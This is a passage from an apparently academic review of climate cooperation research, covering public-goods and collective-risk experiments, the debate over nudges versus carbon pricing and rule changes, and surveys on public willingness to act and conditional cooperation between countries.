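In the experiments above, the experimenter imposed the system of fines. In 2006, the economists Özgür Gürerk, Bernd Irlenbusch and Bettina Rockenbach let participants choose whether to play under one. *The competitive advantage of sanctioning institutions revisited* (Lo Iacono, Przepiorka and colleagues, 2023) repeated their experiment with 1,008 people in seven European laboratories. In each of 30 rounds, each of 12 people chose to join either a group with sanctions or a group without. They then played a public goods game with the others in their group, and the experimenters multiplied each group's fund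 by 1.6 and shared it equally among its members. In the group with sanctions, members could spend a token to add one token to another member's earnings or remove three.

| Last round | Chose sanctions | Given with sanctions, out of 20 | Given without | Earned with sanctions | Earned without |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original, 84 people | 93% | 19.3 | 3.2 | 51.4 | 41.9 |
| Zurich | 97% | 19.8 | 2.0 | 50.1 | 41.2 |
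| Valencia | 92% | 10.7 | 1.3 | 45.3 | 40.8 |
| Oxford | 64% | 14.4 | 2.2 | 42.6 | 41.3 |

In the original experiment, most people avoided the group with sanctions at first but joined it later. Five of the seven new laboratories met all the criteria that Lo Iacono and colleagues had set in advance. In the other two, Oxford and Warsaw, members of the group with sanctions did not earn reliably more than members of the group without them. The result held up well, but it depends on each fund paying only the people in its group. Anyone who stayed away to avoid fines also lost the benefits of cooperation, but a country that stays out of a climate treaty still benefits from its members' emissions cuts.

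In *Institution Formation in Public Goods Games* (2009), the economists Michael Kosfeld, Akira Okada and Arno Riedl studied institutions that also benefited nonmembers. Groups had four players, and the return on each token was 0.4 or 0.65. Players first said whether they would join an institution that would make its members contribute all their tokens. It was set up only if all the volunteers then agreed. With 20 tokens each and a return of 0.4, the payoffs before the small cost of running the institution are as follows.

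| Members of the institution | Each member gets | Each outsider gets |
|---|---|---|
| None | 20 | 20 |
| Three | 24 | 44 |
| Four | 32 | no outsiders |

Three self-interested volunteers should set up the institution without the fourth player, for the same reason that small coalitions form in Barrett's treaty model. In the experiment, volunteers often voted the institution down if somebody had stayed out, and the institutions that groups did set up mostly included everyone. Voting it down costs each volunteer 4 tokens but leaves the holdout with 20 instead of 44. A player who expects that vote does better to join and get 32. Groups that could form an institution cooperated more and earned more than groups that could not.

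In a large group, each volunteer loses far more by refusing to go ahead without a holdout, so the holdout might well expect the others to proceed, as in the earlier example of 200 countries.

What people negotiate about also matters. Under the Paris Agreement, each country decides its own pledge, but some economists would rather have countries negotiate a single commitment that applies to all, such as a minimum carbon price. Suppose four people must agree on contributions in a game where each token contributed returns 0.4 tokens to every player, and the lowest proposal binds them all. If Anna's proposal is the lowest, raising it by one token makes everyone contribute one more, so she gives one token and gets 1.6 back. If she raised a separate pledge by one token, she would get back only 0.4.

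In a 2021 article in *PNAS*, Klaus Schmidt and Axel Ockenfels compared three ways of negotiating contributions to a public good, with players who differed in what they gained from the good and what it cost them. Negotiating one uniform commitment produced more cooperation than negotiating individual commitments, whether or not players could break their promises. It also produced more than negotiating a common commitment tailored to each player's situation. Enforcement helped most when the commitment was uniform, so uniformity did not remove the need for enforcement. *Combating climate change with matching-commitment agreements* uses a mathematical model, rather than an experiment, to study a related scheme in which countries tie their own emissions cuts to those of others. It finds that such agreements can increase both abatement and welfare.

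### A target and a shared danger

In 2008, the biologist Manfred Milinski and colleagues designed a game in which players contribute to avoid a loss rather than to share a gain. Six people start with €40 each and give €0, €2 or €4 in each of ten rounds. If the group has given €120 by the end, the players keep the money they have left. Otherwise they lose it all with a probability they know from the start. The success rates in the last column below come from Thain's review chapter, *Cooperation*.

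| Chance of losing everything if the group falls short | Expected earnings if nobody gives | Earnings if everyone gives €20 | Groups that reached the target |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | €4 | €20 | 50% |
| 50% | €20 | €20 | 10% |
| 10% | €36 | €20 | 0% |

Only the game with a 90% risk shows a coordination failure, since every player would have gained from reaching the target. At 50%, groups did equally well on average whether they reached the target or gave nothing, and at 10% they did better by giving nothing. The results are therefore weaker evidence that people underrate danger than many writers suggest. According to *Evolutionary Dynamics of Strategic Behavior in a Collective-Risk Dilemma*, most groups in the 90% game missed the target by a small margin, which is the worst possible result because they had contributed most of the money and still faced the loss.

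Tavoni, Dannenberg and colleagues (2011), in *Inequality, communication, and the avoidance of disastrous climate change*, added unequal wealth and non-binding pledges to the 50% game, with ten groups of six for each combination. The computer set the contributions for the first three rounds. In the equal groups, everyone gave €2 a round. In the unequal groups, three players gave €4 a round, which left them €28 each for the rest of the game, and three gave nothing and still had €40 each.

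| | Groups that succeeded without pledges | Groups that succeeded with pledges |
|---|---|---|
| Equal wealth | 5 of 10 | 7 of 10 |
| Unequal wealth | 2 of 10 | 6 of 10 |

Unequal groups needed their rich members to give more. If everyone gave €2 in each remaining round, a rich player would keep €26, compared with an expected €20 from giving nothing. A poor player would keep €14, the same as the expected amount from giving nothing. In successful groups, rich and poor players had each given about €20 by the end. In unsuccessful groups, the rich had given €12.83 on average and the poor €18.17. Rich players in successful groups also gave more from the first round in which they had a choice. Afterwards, 90% of the poor players but only 62% of the rich agreed that the rich should have given more.

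Tavoni and colleagues conclude that non-binding pledges increase success dramatically. Across both kinds of group, 13 of 20 groups succeeded with pledges and 7 of 20 without. Chance alone would produce a gap at least that large about one time in nine, so the experiment by itself is only suggestive. Other collective-risk experiments also find that communication helps, though *Communicating sentiment and outlook reverses inaction against collective risks* reports that it helped cooperative players keep going when their group had fallen behind but had no effect on committed free riders.

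Success also depends on who bears the risk and when. In one version Thain reports, 63% of groups succeeded when wealth was unequal but everyone faced the same risk, compared with 13% when the poor faced a higher risk than the rich. In another, 70% of groups succeeded if players would receive their savings the next day, and 36% if they had to wait longer. No group succeeded when the savings would go towards planting trees for future generations. Both problems apply to climate change, which does the most harm to poor people and people not yet born.

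### When nobody knows where the danger lies

Players in all these games knew the target. In 2014, the economists Scott Barrett and Astrid Dannenberg followed *Climate negotiations under scientific uncertainty* with an experiment that varied how precisely players knew the danger point. Hurlstone, White and Newell (2025) describe it in *Threshold uncertainty, early warning signals and the prevention of dangerous climate change*. Each member of a group of ten could contribute up to ten chips costing €0.10 each and ten costing €1 each. Every contributed chip paid each member €0.05, but if the total fell short of the danger point, each member lost €15. Members exchanged proposals and pledges before making a single decision.

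A player who holds back one expensive chip saves €0.95. Suppose the group has just enough to be safe if the player contributes that chip. If the danger point is exactly 150, holding it back costs the player €15. If the danger point could be anywhere between 140 and 160, holding it back raises the chance of catastrophe by only about five percentage points, an expected loss of €0.75.

| Where the danger point could lie | Expected loss from holding back one chip | Groups that avoided catastrophe |
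|---|---|---|
| Exactly 150 | €15 | 80% |
| 145 to 155 | €1.50 | 40% |
| 140 to 160 | €0.75 | 0% |
| 135 to 165 | €0.50 | 0% |
| 100 to 200 | €0.15 | 0% |

Groups stopped succeeding where the expected loss fell below €0.95, as the theory predicts. Better science would therefore have had no effect on success until it narrowed the range to about 16 chips, but narrowing it further would have had a large effect.

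Hurlstone and colleagues thought that a single decision was too unlike real negotiations, in which countries watch one another and knowledge improves over years. They used Milinski's game with 240 people in groups of six, a 90% loss of savings for groups that fell short, and two rounds of pledges. Some groups knew that the danger point was $120. The rest knew only that it lay between $0 and $240, and halfway through, some of these groups received an unexpected warning that narrowed the range.

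| What players knew about the danger point | Average total given | Groups that gave at least $120 |
|---|---|---|
| Exactly $120 | $119 | 90% |
| $0 to $240 throughout | $101 | 30% |
| Narrowed halfway to $84–156 | $109 | 40% |
| Narrowed halfway to $108–132 | $124 | 70% |

The precise warning raised later contributions. But with only ten groups in each row, the difference between 30% and 70% could be due to chance. After that warning, groups could have made themselves completely safe by giving $132, or $22 each, but only two of the ten did. A group that gave the average of $124 still had about a one in three chance of catastrophe.

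Uncertainty also did less damage here than theory predicts. Hurlstone and colleagues calculate that self-interested players facing the widest range would give about $11 in total, but these groups gave $101. Other experiments they review found that people give more when the danger point is uncertain than when there is none. So vague warnings of catastrophe may still encourage emissions cuts, but not necessarily enough. Hurlstone and colleagues also note that when the danger point is uncertain, groups typically propose a target, pledge less than it requires, and then give less than they pledged, and they see a parallel with the Paris Agreement.

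### Can a committed minority tip a group?

Some groups may abandon an old behaviour without fines or a treaty if enough people refuse to go along with it. The sociologist Damon Centola and colleagues tested this in 2018 with 194 people in ten online groups of 20 to 30. In each round, pairs of players saw a picture of a face and earned money if they gave it the same name. Once a group had settled on a name, the researchers added accomplices who always used a different one. The accomplices overturned the old name when they made up about a quarter of the group or more, and failed when they were fewer.

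A minority can change a group's convention because people judge what is normal from a few encounters. Suppose each player uses whichever name came up most often in their last five meetings. If accomplices make up 15% of the group, they account for at least three of those five less than 3% of the time. If they make up 25%, the figure is about 10%, and every player who switches then influences others. But if players remember their last 15 meetings, a minority of 25% accounts for most of them less than 2% of the time. *Mobility, Memory, and Network Structure in Agent-Based Models of Convention Tipping* (2026) puts the usual tipping point at 20–30%, but cites a 2024 survey that found it varies with how people are connected and how they think.

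Centola's test was also easy, as nobody had a reason to prefer the old name and the accomplices lost nothing by standing out. Real pioneers are penalized for being different. If a new custom is worth 2 more to each person than the old one, but anyone who meets a person following the other custom loses 10, switching is worthwhile only if more than 40% of people have already switched. With a penalty of 4, the threshold is 25%, and with a penalty of 2, the first person can switch without losing anything.

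In *Predicting social tipping and norm change in controlled experiments* (2021), James Andreoni, Nikos Nikiforakis and Simon Siegenthaler studied groups of players whose preferences gradually shifted towards a new option, but who paid a penalty if they departed from what others did. A threshold model in the tradition of Granovetter's correctly predicted in 96% of cases whether a group would abandon the old norm. Many groups kept it long after it had become harmful to them. This happened even when members set the penalty themselves, because they set it too high. Helping members see that others would also benefit from a change led most groups to abandon the norm.

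*Tipping to Climate Action* (2025) adds a committed minority to a model of climate and human behaviour. The idea fits habits that people keep mainly because everyone else does, such as serving meat to guests. It fits less well where the old behaviour would stay cheaper even if everyone else gave it up, as with polluting heating, unless the minority's purchases lower the price of clean heating.

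## Field measurements: changing people's choices compared with changing the rules

Participants in laboratory games play for a few euros over an hour or two, while governments need measures that work on millions of people for years. Some measures try to influence people's choices without changing laws or prices, for example with a letter, a label or a reminder. Others change the law or the price. Researchers have tested many measures of both types in the field, but seldom with the same methods.

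### Why two supporters of nudging changed their minds

A nudge changes how a choice is presented but leaves all the options open and their prices the same. One example is enrolling workers in a pension automatically while letting them opt out. The economist Richard Thaler and the lawyer Cass Sunstein made the idea famous in their 2008 book *Nudge*, and many governments set up "nudge units" to test it.

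*The i-frame and the s-frame* (Chater and Loewenstein, 2023) distinguishes two approaches to social problems. In the i-frame (for "individual"), problems are traced to people's weaknesses, and the remedy is to help people choose better. In the s-frame (for "system"), the focus is on laws, prices and institutions. If society is a game, i-frame measures help the players play better and s-frame measures change the rules. Nick Chater and George Loewenstein spent about two decades on i-frame work, which they now call a mistake. They argue that i-frame measures achieve little and distract from rule changes, and that companies opposed to regulation promote them for that reason.

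Their main climate example is the personal carbon footprint. The oil company BP promoted the idea in the early 2000s with an online calculator, which nearly 300,000 people completed in 2004. They also doubt the benefits of a successful nudge. When Swiss suppliers made a more expensive green electricity tariff the default, more than 85% of households kept it for years. But a supplier can assign existing green power to these customers without anyone building another wind farm, just as another polluter can emit what a household saves under an emissions cap. If nearly everyone took the green tariff, demand might raise its price enough to attract investment, but the higher price would also drive away some customers, who would then free-ride on those who stayed.

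In the 1980s, American companies began to replace pensions that paid a guaranteed income with accounts that workers had to fund and manage largely themselves. Behavioural economists responded with automatic enrolment and with plans that raise contributions as pay rises. Chater and Loewenstein argue that neither did much for retirement savings, because many workers would have joined anyway, some withdraw the money when they change jobs, and many employers offer no plan. Australia, which once had lower retirement savings than the United States, made contributions compulsory and banned most withdrawals, and now does far better.

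### Replies from Thaler and Sunstein

Thaler's commentary, one of more than thirty the journal printed with the article, gave Britain as a counterexample. The law there requires employers to offer a workplace pension and to enrol most workers automatically. Contributions started at 1% of pay and rose to 8%, and only about 8% of workers opt out. Thaler argued that forcing everyone to stay in can therefore add little, and that those who leave often seem to have good reasons.

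Chater and Loewenstein count the British reform as mainly a change of rules, because employers must provide the pension. Britain introduced the duty on employers and automatic enrolment together, so the 92% figure cannot show how much each contributed. In their reply, *Where next for behavioral public policy?* (2023), Chater and Loewenstein add that a pension fund shared by many workers protects each of them against poor investments and against outliving their savings, unlike automatic enrolment in an individual account.

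Thaler also argued that average results understate what nudges could do, because researchers can test only what officials allow, which often means rewording a message. He called this permission bias. Chater and Loewenstein reply that the same constraints limit which nudges governments would adopt.

Sunstein, who has worked on more than 2,000 regulations, denied that behavioural scientists had neglected rules. He pointed out that American fuel-economy standards pass a cost-benefit test only because officials count the money the standards save drivers who would otherwise choose the wrong car, and that this reasoning comes from behavioural research. He knew of no case in which a nudge had stopped a stricter rule. Chater and Loewenstein say that other senior officials have told them of such cases, but they agree with him that behavioural scientists' enthusiasm for nudges is not a major cause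 of slow climate policy. Two questions remain: whether nudges also weaken public support for rules, which surveys can test, and how much each approach achieves.

### How much appeals and nudges change

*Meta-analysis of randomised controlled trials testing behavioural interventions to promote household action* (Nisa, Bélanger and colleagues, 2019) combined 144 estimates from field trials covering about three million people. The trials tested ways to encourage people to save energy or water, drive less, recycle, waste less food or eat less meat, without changing any price or rule.

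Such analyses usually measure an effect with Cohen's d, the difference in averages between people who received the intervention and people who did not, divided by the standard deviation, which describes how much people differ from one another. If households use an average of 10,000 kilowatt-hours of electricity a year, with a standard deviation of 5,000, an effect of 0.1 is a saving of 500 kilowatt-hours, or 5%.

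Nisa and colleagues found an average effect of 0.093. Trials with at least 500 people in each group had an average effect of 0.028, equivalent to a saving of 1.4% in the example. The effect was 0.036 for both car use and purchases of efficient appliances, but 0.457 for recycling. Half of the trials lasted a week or less, and the 21 estimates made after a trial had ended showed no lasting benefit on average. There were exceptions, including a message comparing households' water use with their neighbours' that still lowered use by 1.3% after more than two years.

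Nisa and colleagues also describe their average as a 6.6% "probability of benefit", and *Not evolved to save the planet, yet capable to promote pro-environmental action*, a 2025 review, repeats the figure as a 6.6% increase in green behaviour. Both descriptions are wrong, because the figure is the effect size divided by the square root of two. On the usual calculation, a randomly chosen person who received the measure would do better than a randomly chosen person who did not about 52.6% of the time, compared with 50% if the measure did nothing.

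### Correcting for results that nobody published

The average may still be too high, because researchers and journals tend to publish successes. A trial with 50 people in each group reaches the usual standard of statistical significance only if it finds an effect of about 0.4 or more. If journals accept only significant results, published trials of that size will show large effects even when the true effect is tiny. Nisa and colleagues' data fit this pattern. Trials with fewer than 100 people per group had an average effect of 0.335, twelve times that of the largest trials.

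Statisticians correct for publication bias in two main ways. One method plots each trial's effect against its margin of error and extends the trend to a trial with no error. The other, called a selection model, estimates how much less likely an insignificant result is to be published. Hardaker, Asanov and colleagues (2026), in *No evidence that nonincentivized behavioral interventions effectively mitigate climate change*, analyzed Nisa and colleagues' 144 estimates with a technique that combines both methods. Maier, Bartoš and colleagues (2022), in *No evidence for nudging after adjusting for publication bias*, had applied an earlier version to more than 400 nudge effects on health, diet, money and other matters.

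| Evidence | Average effect before correction | After correction |
|---|---|---|
| Household climate measures | 0.093 | 0.000 |
| Household climate measures, selection models only | 0.093 | 0.064 |
| Nudges of all kinds | 0.43 | 0.04 |
| Nudges concerning the environment | 0.48 | 0.01 |

The first two rows use the same data, so the gap between them comes from the method. The combined technique strongly favours an average effect of zero because it gives almost all its weight to the trend between effect and margin of error. Using selection models alone leaves it unclear whether there is an average effect. The trend method assumes that small trials find larger effects because of bias, but small trials may also test stronger measures. For instance, all the nudge trials in Nisa and colleagues' collection were small, and rearranging a canteen may change behaviour more than a leaflet does. Earlier,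 van der Linden and Goldberg's *Alternative meta-analysis of behavioral interventions to promote action on climate change* (2020) averaged the same data in other ways and got at least twice Nisa and colleagues' figure.

Data Colada, a blog on research methods, called the 0.43 average for nudges meaningless because it combines such different things. Bayesian Spectacles' *Rejoinder* responded for Maier and colleagues, whose own analysis found that effects varied between nudges. According to Replication Index's *What is the Effect of Nudging?* (2026), a separate team using a selection model also put the corrected average at about zero. An average of zero with real variation would mean that some nudges work, but it wouldn't show which ones.

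A full record of trials avoids the need to correct for selective publication. The economists Stefano DellaVigna and Elizabeth Linos (2022) obtained all 126 trials that two large American nudge units had run, covering 23 million people. The average nudge raised the share of people who did what the unit wanted by 1.4 percentage points, an increase of about 8% from a low starting level. The average in academic journals was 8.7 points, and DellaVigna and Linos attributed about 70% of the gap to selective publication. Their result shows that cheap nudges have some effect on average, though few of these trials concerned the climate, and most tested letters and emails.

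Magnus Bergquist and colleagues (2023) combined ten meta-analyses on climate behaviour, covering 430 studies. After correcting for publication bias, they found an average gain of 7 percentage points, but only 2 points in trials with more than 9,000 people. The average includes financial incentives, which were among the most effective measures, so it does not measure persuasion alone.

The larger trials agree fairly well on effects of one or two points, which are hard to detect. Hardaker and colleagues calculate that a trial needs about 40,100 people to detect an effect of 0.028 reliably, and only five of the 11 studies with the largest groups had that many.

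### A contest between eleven messages

Meta-analyses compare trials that differ in their participants, measures and outcomes. Vlasceanu, Doell and colleagues (2024), in *Addressing climate change with behavioral science*, removed most of these differences by testing 11 short interventions in a single experiment on 59,440 people in 63 countries. Experts had proposed the interventions because earlier research suggested they would work. A control group read a passage from a literary text instead.

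The best intervention for each outcome raised belief in climate change by 2.3 points on a 100-point scale, support for climate policy by 2.6 points, and willingness to share climate information on social media by 12.1 points. To test behaviour that took effort, the researchers gave participants the option of a dull task, picking out certain numbers from a page, and paid for a tree to be planted for each page completed, up to eight. No intervention increased tree planting, and several reduced it.

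The interventions may have failed to increase planting because they did not motivate people enough to make an effort, or because people had limited time for the survey and spent it on the intervention. The interventions that reduced planting also took the longest. When Vlasceanu and colleagues adjusted for time, five of the 11 interventions appeared to increase planting, but the adjustment was exploratory. The study also measured everything in one sitting, so it cannot show whether any of the effects lasted.

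### What carbon prices and bans achieve

Chater and Loewenstein's clearest figures on the effect of a rule come from San Jose, California, which banned most single-use plastic bags. Bag use per person fell from 3 to 0.3, and workers found 89% fewer bags in storm drains. A ban on one product is easy to enforce, and shoppers have a cheap alternative. Carbon dioxide comes from almost everything people do, so governments have more often put a price on it.

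Niklas Döbbeling-Hildebrandt and colleagues (2024) reviewed 80 evaluations of 21 carbon taxes and trading schemes. The evaluations compared factories, power stations or regions that faced a carbon price with similar ones that did not, before and after the price began. At least 17 of the 21 schemes lowered emissions, and the statistically reliable reductions ranged from 5% to 21%. Correcting for publication bias narrowed that range to 4–15% and lowered the average reduction from about 10% to about 7%. The correction cut the estimated effect of carbon pricing by roughly a third, compared with about nine tenths for nudges.

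These are reductions in the emissions a scheme covers, compared with what would have happened without it, so total emissions may still rise in a growing economy. Carbon prices also weren't assigned to regions at random. A government that introduces one may be subsidising wind farms at the same time, and evaluators then attribute some of the wind farms' effect to the price. If production moves from factories that pay the price to those that don't, the comparison exaggerates the benefit by counting the shifted emissions twice, as a fall in one group and a rise in the other. Randomised trials of nudges largely avoid both problems. Chater and Loewenstein accept weaker evidence for changes to the system, arguing that insisting on randomised trials would rule out most of them, since a government can seldom apply a law to only half its citizens.

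Annika Stechemesser and colleagues (2024) searched emissions data for 41 countries from 1998 to 2022, divided by sector, for sudden falls that did not occur in comparable countries. They then checked which of about 1,500 policies had come into force around the same time. They found 63 large reductions, which totalled between 0.6 and 1.8 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide.

Most of the successes combined several policies. Bans on coal-fired power stations or on petrol and diesel cars produced large emissions cuts when combined with taxes or price incentives, as with coal power in Britain and cars in Norway, but not alone. Taxes, however, worked about as well alone as in combination.

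The method finds only abrupt falls in emissions, so it misses a policy that lowers them by 1% a year for twenty years. It also relies on timing to link a fall to a policy, so it cannot measure what each policy contributed when several arrive together. For these reasons, dividing 63 by 1,500 to get 4% does not give the share of policies that work. The small number of large falls does show that passing a law does not guarantee a result.

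### Charging drivers in New York

On January 5, 2025, New York began charging drivers to enter the busiest part of Manhattan, south of 60th Street. Most cars pay $9 a day at peak times. The Metropolitan Transportation Authority, which runs the scheme and the city's subway, reported that about 27 million fewer vehicles entered the zone in the first year, a fall of 11%. The charge also raised more than $500 million for public transport.

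The authority calculated the 11% against the traffic it expected from earlier years, so the figure depends on that forecast. Economists who compared New York with other American cities found that traffic in the zone also sped up by more than a tenth soon after the charge began, which makes a coincidence unlikely. Neither figure measures emissions. A driver who takes the subway saves nearly all the fuel, while one who parks just outside the zone saves very little.

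Stockholm tried a congestion charge for seven months in 2006, and traffic across the charging boundary fell by about a fifth. When the trial ended, most of the traffic came back, even though drivers had had seven months to discover that they could manage without some of their trips. The city's voters then narrowly backed the charge in a referendum, and traffic fell again when it returned in 2007.

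Voters often dislike a congestion charge until they have lived with it. Chater and Loewenstein cite a laboratory game in which six players chose between two routes. Many voted against a charge at first but changed their minds after seeing that it shortened everyone's journey. Even a charge that takes effect in a day can take years to introduce. New York's required a state law, passed in 2019, and was then delayed for almost six years by planning, lawsuits and a last-minute postponement.

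### Emissions during the 2020 lockdowns

In spring 2020 billions of people stopped commuting and flying within a few weeks. Corinne Le Quéré and colleagues (2020) estimated that by early April the world's daily carbon dioxide emissions were 17% below their average level in 2019. Just under half of the fall came from road and other surface transport. Over the whole year, emissions fell by about 5%, or roughly two billion tonnes, and in 2021 they rose by about as much.

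For comparison, the United Nations Environment Programme calculated in 2019 that limiting warming to 1.5°C would require emissions cuts of 7.6% every year until 2030.

Few people stayed at home to protect the climate. Many had to, because governments had closed schools, borders and workplaces, and others were afraid of catching the virus. The economists Austan Goolsbee and Chad Syverson compared visits to American businesses on either side of boundaries between areas with different restrictions. Visits fell by 60% overall, and legal orders accounted for only 7 percentage points of that. So a good deal of the change was voluntary, but people acted mainly for their own safety. This kind of caution has little or no free rider problem, because people who stay at home avoid infection themselves.

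The reductions did not last because the equipment did not change. The same cars, planes and boilers were still there when the restrictions ended, and most people had good reasons to use them again. Power stations, steelworks and farms had kept running throughout, which is also why such a drastic change in daily life cut emissions by only about a sixth at its peak.

The lockdowns show what happens when people travel much less while almost everything else stays the same. They don't show the most that individuals could do, because they hardly affected diets or home heating. They also closed factories, so part of the 17% had nothing to do with private choices.

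### Effects, duration and cost

The available figures measure different things, so the table below reports only what each one measured. The row on letters covers reports that American electricity companies send to customers, comparing their electricity use with their neighbours'. The economist Hunt Allcott studied these reports in trials with 600,000 households.

| Measure | What changed | Size of change | How long it lasted | Who paid |
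|---|---|---|---|---|
| Letters comparing energy use | Household electricity use | −2% | After two years of letters, faded by 10–20% a year | The electricity company, for printing and postage |
| Nudge-unit trials | Share of people taking the desired action | +1.4 points | Usually measured only in the short term | The government, at low cost |
| Carbon prices | Emissions the price covers | −4% to −15% after correction | Measured while the price applied | Polluters and their customers |
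| New York's charge | Vehicles entering the zone | −11% | First year, with the charge in force | Drivers |
| 2020 lockdowns | World carbon dioxide emissions | −17% at the lowest point, −5% over the year | Months | Nearly everyone: the world economy shrank by about 3% |

The percentages apply to very different totals. In a hypothetical country, household electricity might cause 10% of emissions, and a carbon price might cover 50%. Letters that cut household electricity use by 2% would lower national emissions by 0.2%. A carbon price that cut covered emissions by 7% would lower national emissions by 3.5%, or 17.5 times as much.

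The letters look more effective once their cost is considered. Allcott calculated that an electricity company would have to raise its prices by 11–20% to get the same 2% saving in the short run, so households also respond weakly to prices, at least at first. Much of the advantage of a carbon price comes from its effect on power companies, which can burn gas instead of coal without households noticing. A carbon price that applied only to households might do little better than a letter. Chater and Loewenstein's distinction between individuals and systems therefore partly reflects whether a measure reaches households or companies.

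The two approaches can also work together. Stern (2020), in *A reexamination on how behavioral interventions can promote household action*, objects that Nisa and colleagues tested behavioural measures alone, and argues that such measures do far more when combined with others that remove practical obstacles. Nisa and colleagues cite earlier work by Stern on American energy-saving programmes, in which participation varied as much as tenfold among programmes with similar subsidies, depending on how they were presented to households. Subsidies may get people's attention, while clear information and a trusted sender may then determine whether people apply.

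Stern also thinks that one-off purchases, such as insulation or an efficient car, matter more than daily habits. In their *Reply to 'A reexamination on how behavioral interventions can promote household action'*, Nisa and colleagues point out that behavioural measures had hardly any effect on appliance purchases either. They also cite estimates that eating fewer animal products would cut a person's footprint by 22%, and buying a fuel-efficient car would cut it by 9%. Their trials did not test Stern's claim about combinations, and neither point contradicts it.

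Chater and Loewenstein now want behavioural scientists to spend more time on laws and taxes, using natural experiments, history and comparisons between countries as well as randomised trials. Gal and Rucker (2023), in *Behavioral winter*, doubt that this shift leaves behavioural science much to offer policy. Behavioural science might help decide how to display a carbon tax. A tax shown separately on the price tag may deter more buyers, but it may also turn more voters against the tax.

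## Surveys: what people want, and whether personal action displaces support for policy

A carbon tax or a congestion charge needs public support, at least where voters can remove the government that introduces it. Surveys can measure that support in advance and test Chater and Loewenstein's worry that small personal efforts make people less willing to back a law or a tax.

### Who says they would pay

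In 2021 and 2022, the economists Peter Andre, Teodora Boneva, Felix Chopra and Armin Falk added four questions about global warming to the Gallup World Poll. Interviewers spoke to 129,902 people in 125 countries, which produce 96% of the world's greenhouse gases. They asked each person whether they would give 1% of their household income every month to fight global warming, and how many out of 100 other people in their country they thought would.

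Worldwide, 69% of respondents said they would give 1% of their income to fight global warming, but on average they guessed that only 43% of people in their country would. The average guess was too low in all 125 countries. Willingness was higher in the poorest fifth of countries (78%) than in the richest fifth (62%), which emit far more per person. Across all countries, 89% wanted their national government to do more.

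People who said yes did not have to pay anything, and the question did not specify who would collect the money or how they would spend it. In the typical country with telephone interviews, only 9% of the people sampled took part. The low response rate probably matters less, because the climate questions took a minute and a half near the end of a half-hour interview, so few people can have refused because of them. The answers are also somewhat related to behaviour. In an American sample, people who said yes to the 1% question gave 43% more real money to a climate charity.

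Pluralistic ignorance is psychologists' term for most members of a group misjudging what the others think. It could hold back conditional cooperators, because they would expect too little of everyone else. In the global survey, people who guessed that one percentage point more of their fellow citizens would say yes were 0.46 points more likely to say yes themselves. If the guess caused the willingness, closing the 26-point gap would raise willingness by about 12 points. But people tend to assume that others think as they do, so their guesses may instead reflect their own willingness.

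### Telling people what others think

In *Misperceived Social Norms and Willingness to Act Against Climate Change*, Andre, Boneva and colleagues (2022) had 6,000 Americans each divide $450 between themselves and a climate charity, and carried out the choices of a random few. Some were first told that 62% of Americans try to fight global warming, and they gave $12 (about 5%) more on average than people who were told neither figure. Others were told that 79% of Americans think people should try, and they gave $16 (about 6%) more. Both increases were largest among people who doubted that humans are changing the climate.

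Later experiments have been less encouraging. *Rethinking pluralistic ignorance*, by Kevin Tiede and colleagues, covers five experiments with 5,081 people in Germany and the United States. Milligan (2026), in *Correcting climate 'misperceptions' may not boost climate action*, describes the first, in which 37% of participants said they would donate 1% of their household income to the conservation charity WWF, but 4% did when given the chance. They guessed that 34% of the others would say yes and 23% would donate, so they slightly underestimated how many would say yes and greatly overestimated how many would donate. In later experiments, telling some participants that 68% of people were willing to donate made them more willing to donate but did not increase their actual donations.

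Tiede and colleagues suggest that people who are unsure of a percentage tend to guess towards the middle, so they underestimate large majorities and overestimate small minorities. This can explain part of the gap in the global survey but probably not all of it. If this were the only cause, the average guess about a 69% majority would still be above 50%, but it was 43%.

Barnfield, Szewach and colleagues (2026), in *Information on public opinion has lasting effects on second-order climate beliefs*, showed about 1,400 Germans a page of real poll results on climate policy and compared them with a similar number who did not see it. Two weeks later, the first group's estimates of public support for various policies were still two to three points higher. Those who had started with the lowest estimates of support for a carbon tax raised them by about eight points. But the page did not change participants'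 own opinions or their plans to fly less or change energy supplier. It made them think parliament was more likely to pass climate laws, but that effect was gone within two weeks.

Geiger, Köhler and colleagues (2025), in *What We Think Others Think and Do About Climate Change*, ran a similar test in 11 countries with 3,653 people. The only effect they found was a slight increase in people's willingness to voice their opinion. In *Pluralistic ignorance and climate policies* (2026), Galdikiene, Jaraite and Kajackaite told Americans how many voters support a carbon tax, then gave them $10 to split with a group that lobbies for one. Participants who had underestimated support gave no more than before, and those who had overestimated it gave less. But people who received the information asked for a smaller payment to join a video discussion of climate policy.

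These results conflict less than they seem to. Andre and colleagues had the largest sample, and an experiment with 1,600 people could miss a gain of 5%. Their participants were also dividing the researchers' money, while Tiede's had to give up their own income. Correcting people's beliefs about others seems to have the most effect on whether they speak up, where they fear being alone in their opinion, and little effect on whether they pay, which also costs them money.

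### Do citizens wait for other countries?

Governments often make climate promises conditional. In 2010 the European Union offered to raise its emissions cut from 20% to 30% if other countries also acted. More than 120 countries' pledges under the Paris Agreement depend partly on foreign aid or on what others do. This makes sense if voters will accept costs only when people in other countries bear them too.

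Most people polled say they want their country to act on climate change without waiting for others. Tingley and Tomz (2013), in *Conditional Cooperation and Climate Change*, analysed a 2009 poll of the United States and 12 European countries, in which 79% wanted their side to do as much as it could even if others did less. In a World Bank poll of 16 countries, 86% wanted their country to act whether or not the others reached an agreement, and 8% wanted it to act only if there was one. People who expected climate action to raise energy prices were at least as likely as others to support acting regardless.

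Tingley and Tomz then asked 708 Americans what their country should do if most other countries changed their use of fossil fuels. They scored the answers from −100 for a large increase in American use to 100 for a large cut. The average was 53 if other countries changed nothing, 64 if they made small cuts and over 70 if they made large ones. The average did not fall if other countries burned more. About 55% of participants gave the same answer in every case, 23% consistently followed the other countries, and 5% consistently did the opposite, often to make up for pollution elsewhere. The sample leaned heavily towards Democrats, but Republicans responded similarly.

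Aklin, Buntaine and Mildenberger (2023), in *Conditionality and the Politics of Climate Change*, tested conditional promises directly, with more than 10,000 people in ten high-emitting countries. Participants first said how much their own country should cut emissions by 2030. Later they read about a foreign country's pledge and answered again. For someone who had originally said 40%, the foreign pledge was one of these:

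- 30%, whatever others do
- 30%, plus 10% if others do the same
- 40%, whatever others do
- 40%, plus 10% if others do the same
- 50%, whatever others do

Only the last pledge made people want larger cuts at home, and the increase was slight. The fourth could also reach 50% but had no such effect. The second made people want smaller cuts than the third did, although both could reach 40%. Aklin and colleagues suggest that people may read a condition as a sign that the foreign country isn't serious.

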